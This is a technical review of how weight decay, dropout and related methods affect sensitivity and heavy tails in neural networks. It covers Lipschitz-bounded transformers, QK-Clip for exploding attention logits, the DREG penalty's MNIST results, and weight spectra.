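Ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Newhouse and colleagues had to change the transformer to get a bound. They removed the normalisation layers, used averaged residual connections, and divided the attention scores by the dimension d of the query and key vectors instead of by √d. With these changes, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant as long as its inputs are bounded. Because text is discrete, the bound applies to changes in the token embeddings.

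This worked well at a small scale. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted the next character of Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger public baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may be poorly tuned.

They then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. They started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to reach a given loss as quickly as possible, and kept Muon as the optimiser:

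| Method | Limit per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

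With a bound small enough to be informative, the model had only slightly more than half the baseline's accuracy. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to guarantee anything useful, and four times as much training text. The spectral limits did help keep training stable, since the same design diverged without them.

The bounds are so large partly because the bound for attention contains the square of the largest possible activation, and that maximum grows by a constant factor from layer to layer. The exponent of the overall bound therefore grows roughly with the square of the depth.

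Trained models seem to stay far from this worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The larger activation does not necessarily make the baseline more sensitive, because it normalises its signal before each block, so the signal can grow without making later blocks respond more strongly to a change. Another baseline without limits had a largest activation of only 1,464 and an accuracy of 37.4%. Newhouse and colleagues did not report Jacobians for any of these models, so it is unknown whether the baseline was more sensitive, or by how much.

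One run in the same series used the design of LipsFormer, an earlier transformer built to have a finite Lipschitz constant. It was trained using Muon with an ordinary weight decay of 0.1 and no other limit on the weights, and it reached 30.1% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 10¹³⁰. A tiny constant in LipsFormer's attention formula multiplies the bound by a large factor at every attention layer, so the bound doesn't cleanly measure what weight decay permits. The accuracy isn't a fair comparison either, because LipsFormer skips each residual block at random half the time during training, which is a severe form of dropout for a model that makes a single pass over its data.

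### Attention scores that outgrew weight decay

Moonshot's trillion-parameter language model Kimi K2 provides a test at a much larger scale. The test concerns attention logits, the scores that determine how much each token draws on each of the others. Each score is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, divided by the square root of their dimension. A softmax then turns the scores into weights.

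*Kimi K2* (2025), the model's technical report, describes an earlier run in which a 53-billion-parameter model was trained with Muon and its largest attention logit quickly passed 1,000. Logits of this size often cause sudden jumps in the loss and sometimes make training diverge. The report does not say whether that run used weight decay, but Su Jianlin (苏剑林, 2025) writes in *QK-Clip* that the team had already found weight decay necessary for Muon in a 16-billion-parameter model, and ran into exploding logits when it scaled beyond 100 billion parameters.

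The full K2 run used a weight decay of 0.1, but this was not enough to control the logits. Moonshot added QK-Clip, which checks each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer) separately and scales down its query and key weights after the update if its largest logit exceeds 100. For a logit of 400, it halves both sets of weights, which cuts the logit to 100. Over the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads triggered the clip at least once. After that, every head stayed below 100 without it. In a smaller test with a threshold of 30, clipping had a negligible effect on the loss.

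Why did the limit from weight decay not prevent this? A dot product between a query and a key satisfies

|q · k| ≤ ‖x‖ × ‖x′‖ × (spectral norm of W_q) × (spectral norm of W_k)

where x and x′ are the normalised signals for the two tokens. K2's version of Muon multiplies each update by 0.2√m, where m is the longer side of the matrix, so the limit is 0.2√m/λ. For a matrix whose longer side is 7,168, the width of the model, this is about 169. A normalised signal of that width has a length of about 85. In an ordinary attention layer of this size, the dot product could therefore reach about 200 million. K2's attention is a compressed version, so its exact figures differ, but a limit this loose can't hold logits near 100. Even with a limit of 10 per matrix, the dot product could reach about 700,000.

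The limit also takes effect slowly. At K2's main learning rate of 0.0002, decay takes about 50,000 steps to remove 63% of any excess over the balance point. The logits started to fall after roughly 70,000 of K2's 230,000 steps, which would fit with decay acting this slowly, but Moonshot did not test this explanation.

Moonshot saw exploding logits more often with Muon than with AdamW, even though only Muon gives decay a strict spectral limit. The company hypothesizes that Adam's updates are large in just a few directions, while Muon's are equally large in all directions and so more likely to reinforce those already large in the weights. Attention then multiplies the growth in the query matrix by the growth in the key matrix. The exploding logits are compatible with Newhouse and colleagues' results, because a matrix can grow quickly and still be far below its limit.

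*Musec* (2026) found spectral norms of 300 to 400 in the attention and feed-forward matrices of a medium-sized NanoGPT model trained with Muon at a high learning rate of 0.2. Moonshot's QK-Clip, which acts only on the query and key matrices, partly restrained their norms but not the others, whereas two methods that clip the spectrum in the optimiser kept every norm below 10. Weight decay of 0.1 would have limited the norms to 10 under the simple formula, so the Muon runs presumably used much less decay or scaled up their updates.

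Other developers have met the same problem. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using QK-Clip against growing logits under Muon. Several of the model's heads share one key matrix, so less of the reduction is applied to the keys to keep repeated clipping from shrinking the shared weights to zero. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a solution without clipping. The developers applied Muon to each head's weights separately, and the attention logits stayed stable throughout pretraining.

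GLM-5's result can't come from a tighter weight decay limit. When Muon treats all the heads as one matrix, each head's share of the update has a spectral norm of at most 1. When it treats them separately, each head's update has a spectral norm of exactly 1. Apart from any change in the scaling factor, the limit per head is therefore no lower. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that applying Muon to the whole matrix ties the heads' updates together. GLM-5's developers likewise say that separate updates let the heads change at different scales.

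Large attention logits don't always keep growing. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found a maximum attention logit of about 4,800 in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Further training with AdamW or Muon changed this maximum by no more than 1%. The largest logits came mainly from the biases added to the queries and keys. Spectral limits on the weight matrices don't cover biases, and weight decay usually doesn't either.

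## A 2026 MNIST study of the largest input gradients

A limit on each layer's largest stretch applies to every input, but a network within that limit could still be stable on most images and very sensitive to small changes in a few. Martnishn and Anderson, who explicitly make the claim about weight decay and dropout, measured how sensitivity varies between examples in small classifiers of handwritten digits. They mainly aimed to test their own penalty, DREG (Differential Regularization), and they give no figures for weight decay or dropout.

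### What DREG penalises

DREG tracks how strongly each layer's output responds to the network's original input. Let S_l be the Jacobian of layer l's output with respect to the input. As in the earlier product formula, each layer adds a factor:

S_l = D_l W_l S_(l−1)

where D_l holds the slopes of the activation function (the gates, in a ReLU network). The training objective is then

task loss + λ × average over examples of (‖S₁‖_F² + … + ‖S_L‖_F²)

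with λ set to 10^(−2.5), or about 0.003.

DREG penalises amplification directly. In a chain of single weights, S_l is the product of the first l weights, so a thousandfold gain makes DREG's sum of squares at least a million (1000²), regardless of the number of layers. The sum of squared weights is only 65.9 when the same gain is spread evenly over fifty layers. But DREG requires a lot of computation, because following the derivatives for all 784 pixels of an MNIST image takes roughly as much as 784 forward passes.

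The name covers more than one penalty, however. The paper's appendix gives a formula with only the final output's Jacobian, which is the penalty that Hoffman and colleagues used in 2019. In a follow-up from June, Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, replaces the accumulated Jacobian with each layer's own:

(1/L) × Σ_l Σᵢ φ′(zᵢ)² ‖Wᵢ‖²

where Wᵢ is the row of weights coming into unit i and φ′(zᵢ) is the slope of its activation. Sokolić and colleagues had proposed a per-layer Jacobian penalty in 2016, after noting that the full one can be very expensive.

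With ReLU units, the June version is a form of weight decay. A unit's slope is 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not, so on average the penalty shrinks each unit's weights in proportion to how often the unit is active. The June version therefore has the same weakness as weight decay in deep networks. For a chain of fifty active units, the penalty is the sum of squared weights divided by fifty. The MNIST results presumably come from the accumulated version in the paper's main text.

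### The MNIST results

Martnishn and Anderson trained networks with two hidden layers in four sizes. They used either ReLU units or units that each learn their own cubic polynomial, and they trained with no regulariser, DREG, spectral normalisation or a penalty on the input gradient. Each combination ran with three random seeds. They then measured the length of the input gradient on every test image and computed the tail ratio, the 99th percentile divided by the mean. For the ReLU networks:

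| Hidden units | Accuracy, none | Accuracy, DREG | Accuracy, spectral | Tail ratio, none | Tail ratio, DREG | Tail ratio, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 16 | 96.33% | 96.05% | 94.70% | 17.79 | 13.81 | 7.35 |
| 128, 64 | 97.62% | 97.46% | 95.74% | 28.96 | 18.51 | 7.80 |
| 256, 128 | 97.87% | 97.20% | 96.11% | 34.28 | 18.61 | 7.80 |
| 512, 256 | 97.97% | 97.24% | 95.90% | 35.60 | 20.48 | 8.07 |

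DREG lowered the average tail ratio of the ReLU networks by 39% and cost 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. Spectral normalisation lowered the ratio much further but cost 1.6 to 2.1 points. (The paper's headline figure, a 23.1% reduction in "peak gradient volatility", compares polynomial networks that use DREG with the average of all the others, including ReLU networks that also use DREG.)

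The tail ratio excludes the most extreme 1% of examples. In the polynomial networks with 128 and 64 hidden units, DREG lowered the ratio from 29.1 to 18.4, but the largest gradient on any test image rose from 12.5 to 19.7.

The input-gradient penalty was almost certainly too weak to be a fair baseline. In the smallest polynomial networks, the mean gradient was 0.224 with or without the penalty, and the largest was 26.945 with it and 26.946 without. By contrast, Hoffman and colleagues' Jacobian penalty reduced the average norm about thirtyfold on MNIST. If the input-gradient penalty had the same coefficient as DREG, even a gradient of length 3, around the 99th percentile, would add only 0.03 to the loss.

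### The evidence on weight decay and dropout

Martnishn and Anderson report that in preliminary experiments, weight decay and dropout lowered the mean gradient but reduced the tail ratio much less than DREG did at comparable accuracy. They give no measurements, decay coefficients or dropout rates for these experiments. Their appendix lists only DREG, spectral normalisation and the input-gradient penalty as regularisers in the MNIST tests.

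Even without figures, the statement suggests that both methods made the largest gradients smaller. The 99th percentile equals the mean times the tail ratio. If weight decay lowered the mean and left the ratio unchanged, the 99th percentile fell by the same proportion as the mean, or by more if the ratio also fell slightly.

Shrinking every gradient by the same factor doesn't change the tail ratio. Halving all the gradients in the largest ReLU baseline would lower the mean from 0.102 to 0.051 and the 99th percentile from 3.63 to 1.82. DREG's figures for that network are 0.082 and 1.68, so halving would be about as good on the extreme examples and better on average. But the tail ratio would still be 35.6, compared with 20.5 for DREG.

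A low tail ratio isn't a sign of robustness either. A linear classifier has the same logit Jacobian at every input, so the tail ratio of its Jacobian norm is exactly 1. Yet the linear classifier of 3s and 7s that Goodfellow and colleagues tested in 2014 got 99% of the attacked digits wrong.

### Why the baseline's ratio doubled

Martnishn and Anderson interpret the rise from 17.79 to 35.60 as a sign that larger networks have more extreme sensitivity. The figures behind the ratio suggest something different:

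| Test images | Smallest ReLU baseline | Largest ReLU baseline | Largest with DREG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3.67% | 2.03% | 2.76% |
| Mean gradient | 0.169 | 0.102 | 0.082 |
| 95th percentile | 1.136 | 0.172 | 0.496 |
| 99th percentile | 3.006 | 3.631 | 1.679 |
| Largest gradient | 5.298 | 8.347 | 2.965 |
| Tail ratio | 17.79 | 35.60 | 20.48 |

From the smallest baseline to the largest, the 99th percentile rose by 21% and the mean fell by 40%. If the mean had stayed at 0.169, the ratio would have reached only 21.5. But the single largest gradient rose by 58%, so the larger networks were steeper by that measure.

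The mean could have fallen simply because the larger networks were more confident. That depends on which gradient the study measured, which the paper does not specify for MNIST. The results suggest it was the gradient of the loss, which is nearly zero on confidently correct examples and large on confident mistakes. In the largest baseline, the gradient's length increases 21-fold between the 95th and 99th percentiles. That network misclassifies 2.03% of the images, so if the mistakes have the largest gradients, they would begin near the 98th percentile, within the range of this increase.

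The networks with spectral normalisation also suggest that the study measured the gradient of the loss. If every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, the gradient of a single logit can't be longer than 1, and the Jacobian of the probabilities has a Frobenius norm below 0.7, but the gradient of the loss can reach √2, or about 1.41. The largest gradient in the smallest of these ReLU networks averaged 1.08, which is above the first two limits. This is only suggestive, because spectral normalisation usually relies on approximate norms, but Martnishn's June paper also defines the input-gradient penalty using the gradient of the loss.

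If this is right, the tail ratio largely reflects the error rate. If the gradient had the same length on every misclassified image and were zero on all the others, then for any error rate e above 1%, the 99th percentile would be that length and the mean would be e times it. The ratio would be 1/e, so it would rise as the network got more accurate. Real networks don't divide images this sharply, but the ratio times the error rate is similar across the four ReLU baselines, at 0.65, 0.69, 0.73 and 0.72. Most of the apparent growth in extreme sensitivity could therefore come from larger networks making fewer mistakes.

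For the ReLU networks with DREG, the same product is between 0.47 and 0.57. DREG evidently made the gradients more even by more than its slightly higher error rate would explain. But smaller logits could have had this effect without changing any decision. Take a two-class classifier that is right on 98% of examples, with a margin of 6, and wrong on 2%, with a margin of −6. Let the gradient of the difference between its logits have length 4 everywhere. Halving all the logits then has the following effect on the loss gradient:

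| | Original logits | Halved logits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on correct examples | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| Gradient on wrong examples | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| Mean gradient | 0.089 | 0.131 |
| Tail ratio | 45 | 15 |

The tail ratio falls by two thirds even though the classifier is no more robust. DREG had a similar effect on the largest ReLU network, where it nearly tripled the 95th percentile and halved the 99th. Weight decay also limits the growth of the logits, so a strong enough coefficient might lower the tail ratio in the same way.

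The paper's better evidence for DREG comes from five synthetic regression datasets, where it reports the gradient of the output itself. DREG lowered the 90th percentile of that gradient by 32% to 88%, while test error changed by no more than about 4%. Confidence can't explain this result, and neither can a simple shrinking of the outputs, because the networks still fit their targets about as well. These experiments did not include weight decay or dropout.

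### Later comparisons with weight decay and dropout

*ChainzRule* (Martinsh, 2026), a companion paper apparently by the same researcher with the surname spelled differently, does include both methods. It used the Pima Diabetes data, which cover 768 patients. The ReLU networks had tail ratios of 1.07 to 1.09 with weight decay, dropout or neither, while polynomial networks with DREG had ratios of 1.01 to 1.02. These results held for training sets of 32 to 614 patients.

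Weight decay and dropout therefore made little difference to the ratio, but they had little tail to suppress, since even in the ordinary networks the 99th percentile was only 7% to 9% above the mean. The comparison also changed the activation function and the penalty together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of DREG.

These ratios are probably so much lower than the MNIST ones because they describe a different gradient. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks Achieve Competitive Accuracy and Gradient Stability* (2026), which reports the same ranges, calls the ratio a "label-free" diagnostic. The gradient of the loss requires labels, so the Pima figures must come from a derivative of the network's output. Martnishn also argues that a high ratio means rare gradients dominate the direction of the training updates, but those updates depend on the training gradient, which is a different quantity.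 Martnishn's company, Sentivity AI, uses the method commercially and monitors the ratio as a sign of reliability.

The June paper on DREG compared six options, including weight decay and dropout, in 960 runs. It reports only accuracy, which averaged 76.70% with DREG, 76.55% with dropout, 76.37% with weight decay and 76.27% with no regulariser. The difference between DREG and dropout was not statistically significant.

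Martnishn and Anderson also made one comparison under adversarial attack, using CIFAR-10. They attached a polynomial classifier with DREG to a standard image network and compared it with a classifier of the same size that used dropout. The DREG version was 1.0 percentage point more accurate under projected gradient descent, but the two classifiers also differed in activation function and layer normalisation.

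### Extreme values in other studies

Few studies report extreme values of the Jacobian under weight decay or dropout, but those that do suggest that both methods can lower them. For *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, another version of their study of Lipschitz bounds, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They varied the dropout rate from 0 to 0.4 and, in separate runs without dropout, the weight decay coefficient from 0 to 0.0025. The largest Jacobian norm on any training image fell as the dropout rate rose and, apart from some small noise, as weight decay increased.

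This is evidence that the two methods lower the largest sensitivity as well as typical sensitivity. Smaller logits may account for part of the fall, as with the average norms in earlier experiments. A maximum also depends on how many examples the researchers check. For a ResNet18 on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found an average maximum of 220 in random subsets of 50,000 images and 262 in subsets of 400,000.

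A penalty aimed at the Lipschitz constant can reduce the Jacobian norm more than weight decay does. *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization* (2022) compared the two on autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. The Lipschitz penalty gave smaller average and maximum squared Jacobian norms over the training data than either L1 or L2 decay.

Khromov and Singh's results also show why the choice of gradient matters when studying extreme values. In a residual network trained with weight decay, misclassified images had large Jacobian norms more often than correctly classified ones, but the correlation between an image's loss and its Jacobian norm was only 0.03. If the MNIST networks behaved similarly, the images with the largest loss gradients were mostly misclassified ones, not necessarily those where the network's output was most sensitive.

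## Heavy tails across layers and in training noise

The tail ratio compares one trained network's input gradients across many examples. Extreme values can also arise when random numbers multiply one another, and two such cases have a mathematical theory: a signal that passes through many random layers, and a weight that training rescales by a random factor at every step. Weight decay affects both. Papers on these subjects speak of "heavy tails", meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, but the phrase can refer to at least four different things:

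| Quantity | What varies |
|---|---|
| A unit's value at one input | The network's weights, drawn at random |
| A weight | The training step or the training run |
| The noise in a training gradient | The batch of examples and any dropout mask |
| The size of an input gradient | The example, for one fixed network |

Any one of these can have a heavy tail when another doesn't.

### Units in a random network

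Suppose we believe, before seeing any data, that each weight w comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². This belief is called a Gaussian prior, and its probability density is proportional to exp(−w²/2σ²). To find the most probable weights given the data, we minimise the negative logarithm of the data's probability plus the sum of w²/2σ² over all weights. This sum is an L2 penalty with coefficient 1/σ², so a smaller σ corresponds to stronger weight decay.

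Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, worked out what this prior implies for the units. They fixed one input, drew all the weights at random, and asked how a single unit's value varies from draw to draw. Their tail parameter, written τ here, is the smallest number for which

P(|unit| ≥ x) ≤ a × exp(−(x/c)^(1/τ))

holds for some constants a and c. A larger τ means a heavier tail. They proved that τ = ℓ/2 in layer ℓ, for the ReLU and for other activation functions that grow linearly in at least one direction. The parameter is 1/2 in the first layer (a normal tail), 1 in the second (an exponential tail) and 3/2 in the third.

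Products of independent normal variables show the effect. With one unit per layer and no gates, the value in layer ℓ is the input times ℓ random weights. If each weight has a standard deviation of 1, so does their product, but large values become far more common:

| Weights multiplied | τ | Chance of exceeding 5 in size | Chance of exceeding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 7 × 10²² |
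| 2 | 1 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 92,000 |
| 3 | 3/2 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 2,700 |

The most likely way for ℓ weights to have a product of x is for each to have size x^(1/ℓ). Their squares then add up to ℓ × x^(2/ℓ), the same minimum that let a deep chain amplify its input with only a small weight decay penalty. The probability of a product this large falls roughly like exp(−ℓx^(2/ℓ)/2), which gives the tail parameter of ℓ/2.

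Stronger decay doesn't change τ. In a network without biases, halving σ divides every third-layer unit by 8, so extreme values stay just as large relative to typical ones.

Width matters more, because a sum of many random terms is closer to normal. One measure of this closeness is kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square, which is 3 for a normal distribution. For a ReLU network with n units in each hidden layer and no biases, the kurtosis in layer ℓ is 3(1 + 5/n)^(ℓ−1). With 1,000 units per layer, it is 3.03 in the third layer and 4.9 in the hundredth, compared with about 376 in the hundredth layer with 100 units per layer. The theorem gives the same τ at any finite width, but in a wide, shallow network the heavy part of the tail is so far out that it hardly matters.

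The result also applies to sensitivity, because the output of a ReLU network without biases equals its Jacobian times its input. A huge output therefore requires a huge Jacobian, so across random networks the spectral norm of the Jacobian has a tail at least as heavy as the output's.

Vladimirova and colleagues also translated the prior into an approximate penalty on the units, proportional to |u|^(2/ℓ), where u is the unit's value and ℓ is its layer. They describe the penalty as regularising deeper layers more strongly, but it penalises large values less in those layers. A value of 1,000 adds a million to the penalty in the first layer and 100 in the third.

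L1 decay would make the tails heavier still. According to *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021), each layer adds the tail parameter of its weights. L1 decay corresponds to a prior with exponential tails, so each layer adds 1 instead of 1/2.

Bounded activation functions such as tanh rule out heavy tails in the units. Layer normalisation also bounds its n outputs before the learned scale and shift, because their squares add up to n and so none can exceed √n. Vladimirova and colleagues say that normalisation makes no difference, which can't be right for layer normalisation.

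These results concern the prior, not a trained network. The prior describes a network at the start of training if the initial weights are normal, but training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data. Vladimirova and colleagues left open the question of how the distribution looks after training. Trained models can have very large activations, as Newhouse and colleagues' baseline transformer did, but a single maximum doesn't show the shape of a tail or what caused it.

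### Weights that training multiplies at random

Suppose a model has one weight w and predicts y from a single input a, with loss ½(aw − y)². An SGD step on one example is

w ← w − αa(aw − y) = (1 − αa²)w + αay

The factor in front of w changes with each example. If its absolute value exceeds 1 for some examples, a run of those examples can make the weight many times larger, even if the factor shrinks the weight on average.

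The tail index κ measures how often this happens. The chance that |w| exceeds a large number t falls like t^(−κ), so a smaller index means a heavier tail, and the variance is infinite if κ is 2 or less. To find κ, let M be the random multiplier. When |w| is very large, the added term hardly matters, so the next |w| exceeds t if the current one exceeds t/|M|. This has probability proportional to (t/|M|)^(−κ), which is t^(−κ) × |M|^κ. For the distribution to stay the same from step to step, the average of |M|^κ must be 1.

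Take a multiplier that is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The index is 1, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If weight decay subtracts 0.1 from each multiplier, the condition becomes 0.4^κ + 1.4^κ = 2, and the index rises to about 1.74:

| Decay per step | Multipliers | Tail index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4, 1.4 | 1.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.3, 1.3 | 2.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.2, 1.2 | 3.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.1, 1.1 | 7.27 |
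| 0.5 | 0, 1 | no power-law tail |

This changes the shape of the tail, which a simple rescaling would not. Raising a threshold 1,000-fold makes it 1,000 times less likely to be exceeded when the index is 1, and about 170,000 times less likely when the index is 1.74. But reaching 1.74 takes an enormous amount of decay. A more typical setting, which multiplies the weights by 0.9999 at each step, would raise the index only from 1 to 1.0008.

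Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, proved that SGD on linear regression can produce heavy-tailed weights even when the data are normally distributed. For d independent inputs with variance v and batches of b examples, the weights have infinite variance once the learning rate reaches 2b/(v(d + b + 1)). With 100 inputs of variance 1, this threshold is about 0.02 for a batch size of 1 and 0.33 for a batch size of 20. Higher learning rates and smaller batches make the tail heavier.

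This can happen even when the noise in the gradients isn't heavy-tailed. In the two-multiplier example, the added term could be 1 or −1 at every step and the weight would still have a power-law tail. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2020) extended the argument to a broad class of optimisers and to losses with more than one minimum. Under the paper's conditions, the tail of the weights lies between two power laws.

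The effect of weight decay on the tail is disputed. Hodgkinson and Mahoney list an L2 penalty among the factors that make the tail heavier. Jiao and Keller-Ressel (2024), in *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent*, proved the opposite for a continuous approximation of SGD on linear regression, where the upper and lower bounds on the tail index both rise with the penalty (a higher index means a lighter tail).

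Whether weight decay lightens the tail seems to depend on the learning rate. In linear regression the multiplier M = 1 − αa² can't exceed 1, so it is large in size only when it is very negative, which happens when a step overshoots the minimum. Weight decay subtracts a small amount δ from the multiplier, which makes a negative multiplier larger in size. If the multipliers 0.6 and −1.3 are equally likely, for example, subtracting 0.1 lowers the index from 1.79 to 1.47, which means a heavier tail. Subtracting δ changes the average of M² by about −2δ times the average multiplier. Near an index of 2, decay therefore lightens the tail as long as the average multiplier is positive, which it usually is unless the learning rate is so high that a typical step overshoots.

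Jiao and Keller-Ressel's formula also implies that ordinary penalties have little effect. In their test on images of handwritten digits, the upper limit on the index was 2.91 without a penalty, and an L2 coefficient of 0.1 would raise it to only 2.93 according to the formula. They ran all their experiments without a penalty, so they did not test this prediction.

It is less clear how much of the theory carries over to neural networks. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues reported that fully connected and convolutional networks behaved as predicted, but their estimator assumes that the weights follow an α-stable distribution, a family whose index can't exceed 2. In Jiao and Keller-Ressel's linear models, α-stable fits greatly exaggerated the tails, and a t-distribution fitted much better. When Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues replaced SGD with RMSProp, which rescales gradients as Adam does, most estimates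 of the index were close to 2, the value for a normal distribution. The weights of a language model trained with AdamW may therefore not have these heavy tails.

Heavy-tailed weights don't imply uneven sensitivity across examples either. A linear model is equally sensitive at every input, even if its weights have infinite variance across training runs.

### Dropout as a random multiplier

Dropout also makes the multiplier random, but this alone doesn't create a power law. Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu (2024), in *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models*, studied linear regression with dropout on the inputs, without rescaling the remaining inputs. With one weight and the full data set at every step, the multiplier is 1 if the mask drops the input and 1 − αs if it doesn't, where α is the learning rate and s is the sum of the squared inputs. If αs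 is below 2, neither multiplier exceeds 1 in absolute value. Li and colleagues proved that, for any number of weights, a similar limit on the learning rate makes the effect of the starting weights die out in every moment (the average of any power), which rules out a power-law tail.

With SGD the examples are random as well, and the learning rate that their proof allows depends on the moment. The one-weight case shows what dropout adds. At a dropout rate of q, the condition for the tail index is

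q × 1 + (1 − q) × (average of |1 − αa²|^κ) = 1

which holds exactly when the average in brackets is 1. Skipping some of the steps therefore leaves the index unchanged.

The usual form of dropout also scales up the inputs it keeps, which changes the multiplier to 1 − αa²/(1 − q)². This has the same effect on the tail as multiplying the learning rate by 1/(1 − q)², which is 4 at a dropout rate of 0.5. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues' results for normal data imply that the weights then have a heavier tail. So in this simple model, dropout at a fixed learning rate makes extreme weights more likely, even though its average penalty acts like weight decay.

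There is less evidence for deep networks. Hodgkinson and Mahoney note that their framework can include dropout but derive no result for it. In *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied a method closely related to dropout, which adds normal noise to the activations or multiplies them by it. They found that the injected noise makes the noise in the training gradients heavy-tailed and asymmetric, which biases training and makes the networks perform worse. Because this result is about noise in the training gradients, it doesn't show whether the trained networks' input gradients had a heavier tail.

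### Singular values under weight decay and dropout

Another line of research studies the spectrum of a trained weight matrix W, meaning the eigenvalues of WᵀW. These are the squares of W's singular values. For a large matrix of independent normal entries, the eigenvalues fill a range with a sharp upper edge. Training pushes some eigenvalues past that edge, and in many large models the upper part of the spectrum follows a power law.

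Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how an L2 penalty (coefficient 0.0001) and dropout affected two fully connected layers of a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They tracked each layer's stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm of its weight matrix divided by the squared spectral norm. This ratio is 1,000 for the 1,000-by-1,000 identity matrix and 1 for a matrix that keeps a single direction. Training lowered the stable rank even without a regulariser, and both methods lowered it further.

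With dropout, the largest eigenvalues were also much larger than in the unregularised network, and Martin and Mahoney say the L2 penalty gave a similar result. The most these layers can stretch an input therefore seems to have grown under both methods. However, Yoshida and Miyato found that weight decay shrank every singular value of a DenseNet matrix, so the effect evidently depends on the network or the training settings.

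The regulariser did not produce a power-law spectrum in either case. Martin and Mahoney obtained one in the first of the two layers by reducing the batch size from 500 to 2, with no explicit regularisation. This fits the theory of random multipliers, in which smaller batches make the weights heavier-tailed, but a heavy-tailed spectrum doesn't require heavy-tailed weights. The earlier rank-one matrix, for example, has a million identical entries but only one nonzero singular value. Hodgkinson and Mahoney also note that a power-law spectrum could come from extreme weights or from strong correlations between ordinary ones, and their proof covers only the weights.

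Researchers now use the exponent of the power law to judge how well a layer has trained. As with the tail index, a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, in which an exponent from 2 to 4 means the layer is well regularised, below 2 suggests overfitting and above 4 suggests too little training. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) studied a small network whose test accuracy rose long after it had fitted its training data. With a weight decay of 0.01, the exponent levelled off near 2 while test accuracy stayed at its peak, but without weight decay, test accuracy later collapsed.

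He, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDecay*, used the exponent to set weight decay separately for each matrix in a language model. Every 500 steps, their method estimates each matrix's exponent from the largest half of its eigenvalues, then sets

decay = base × (s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) × (exponent − smallest) / (largest − smallest))

where "smallest" and "largest" are the extreme exponents in the model. With s₁ = 0.67 and s₂ = 5, the matrix with the heaviest tail gets 0.67 times the base decay and the one with the lightest gets 5 times. Query and key matrices tend to have the heaviest tails and feed-forward matrices the lightest.

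The models had 60 million to 1 billion parameters and trained with Adam on web text. The table gives the best perplexity on held-out text among three base decay values:

| Parameters | No decay | Same decay everywhere | AlphaDecay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 33.23 | 32.39 | 31.56 |
| 135 million | 24.60 | 22.99 | 22.55 |
| 350 million | 18.62 | 16.74 | 16.66 |
| 1 billion | 16.11 | 14.66 | 14.55 |

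AlphaDecay beat the best uniform decay at every model size, but by much less in the two larger models. It also applies more decay in total than its base value suggests. The extra decay probably doesn't explain the gain at 135 million parameters, because a finer search found that increasing uniform decay stopped helping at about 0.000009, where it was still worse than AlphaDecay. With AdamW, uniform decay was still improving at 0.1, the largest value He and colleagues tried, so stronger uniform decay might have reduced AlphaDecay's advantage.

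The method also made the exponents more similar across the model. They fell in the feed-forward matrices, which got more decay, and rose in the attention matrices, which got less. Stronger decay therefore seems to give a matrix's spectrum a heavier tail, as the lower stable rank in Martin and Mahoney's experiment would suggest. But for a single weight under random multipliers, decay usually makes the tail of the weight's distribution lighter.

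Shrinking a whole matrix doesn't change its exponent, so decay must have this effect by changing what the matrix learns. For the same reason, you can't tell from the exponent how far the matrix can stretch a vector. He and colleagues judged the models by perplexity and did not measure their sensitivity to inputs.
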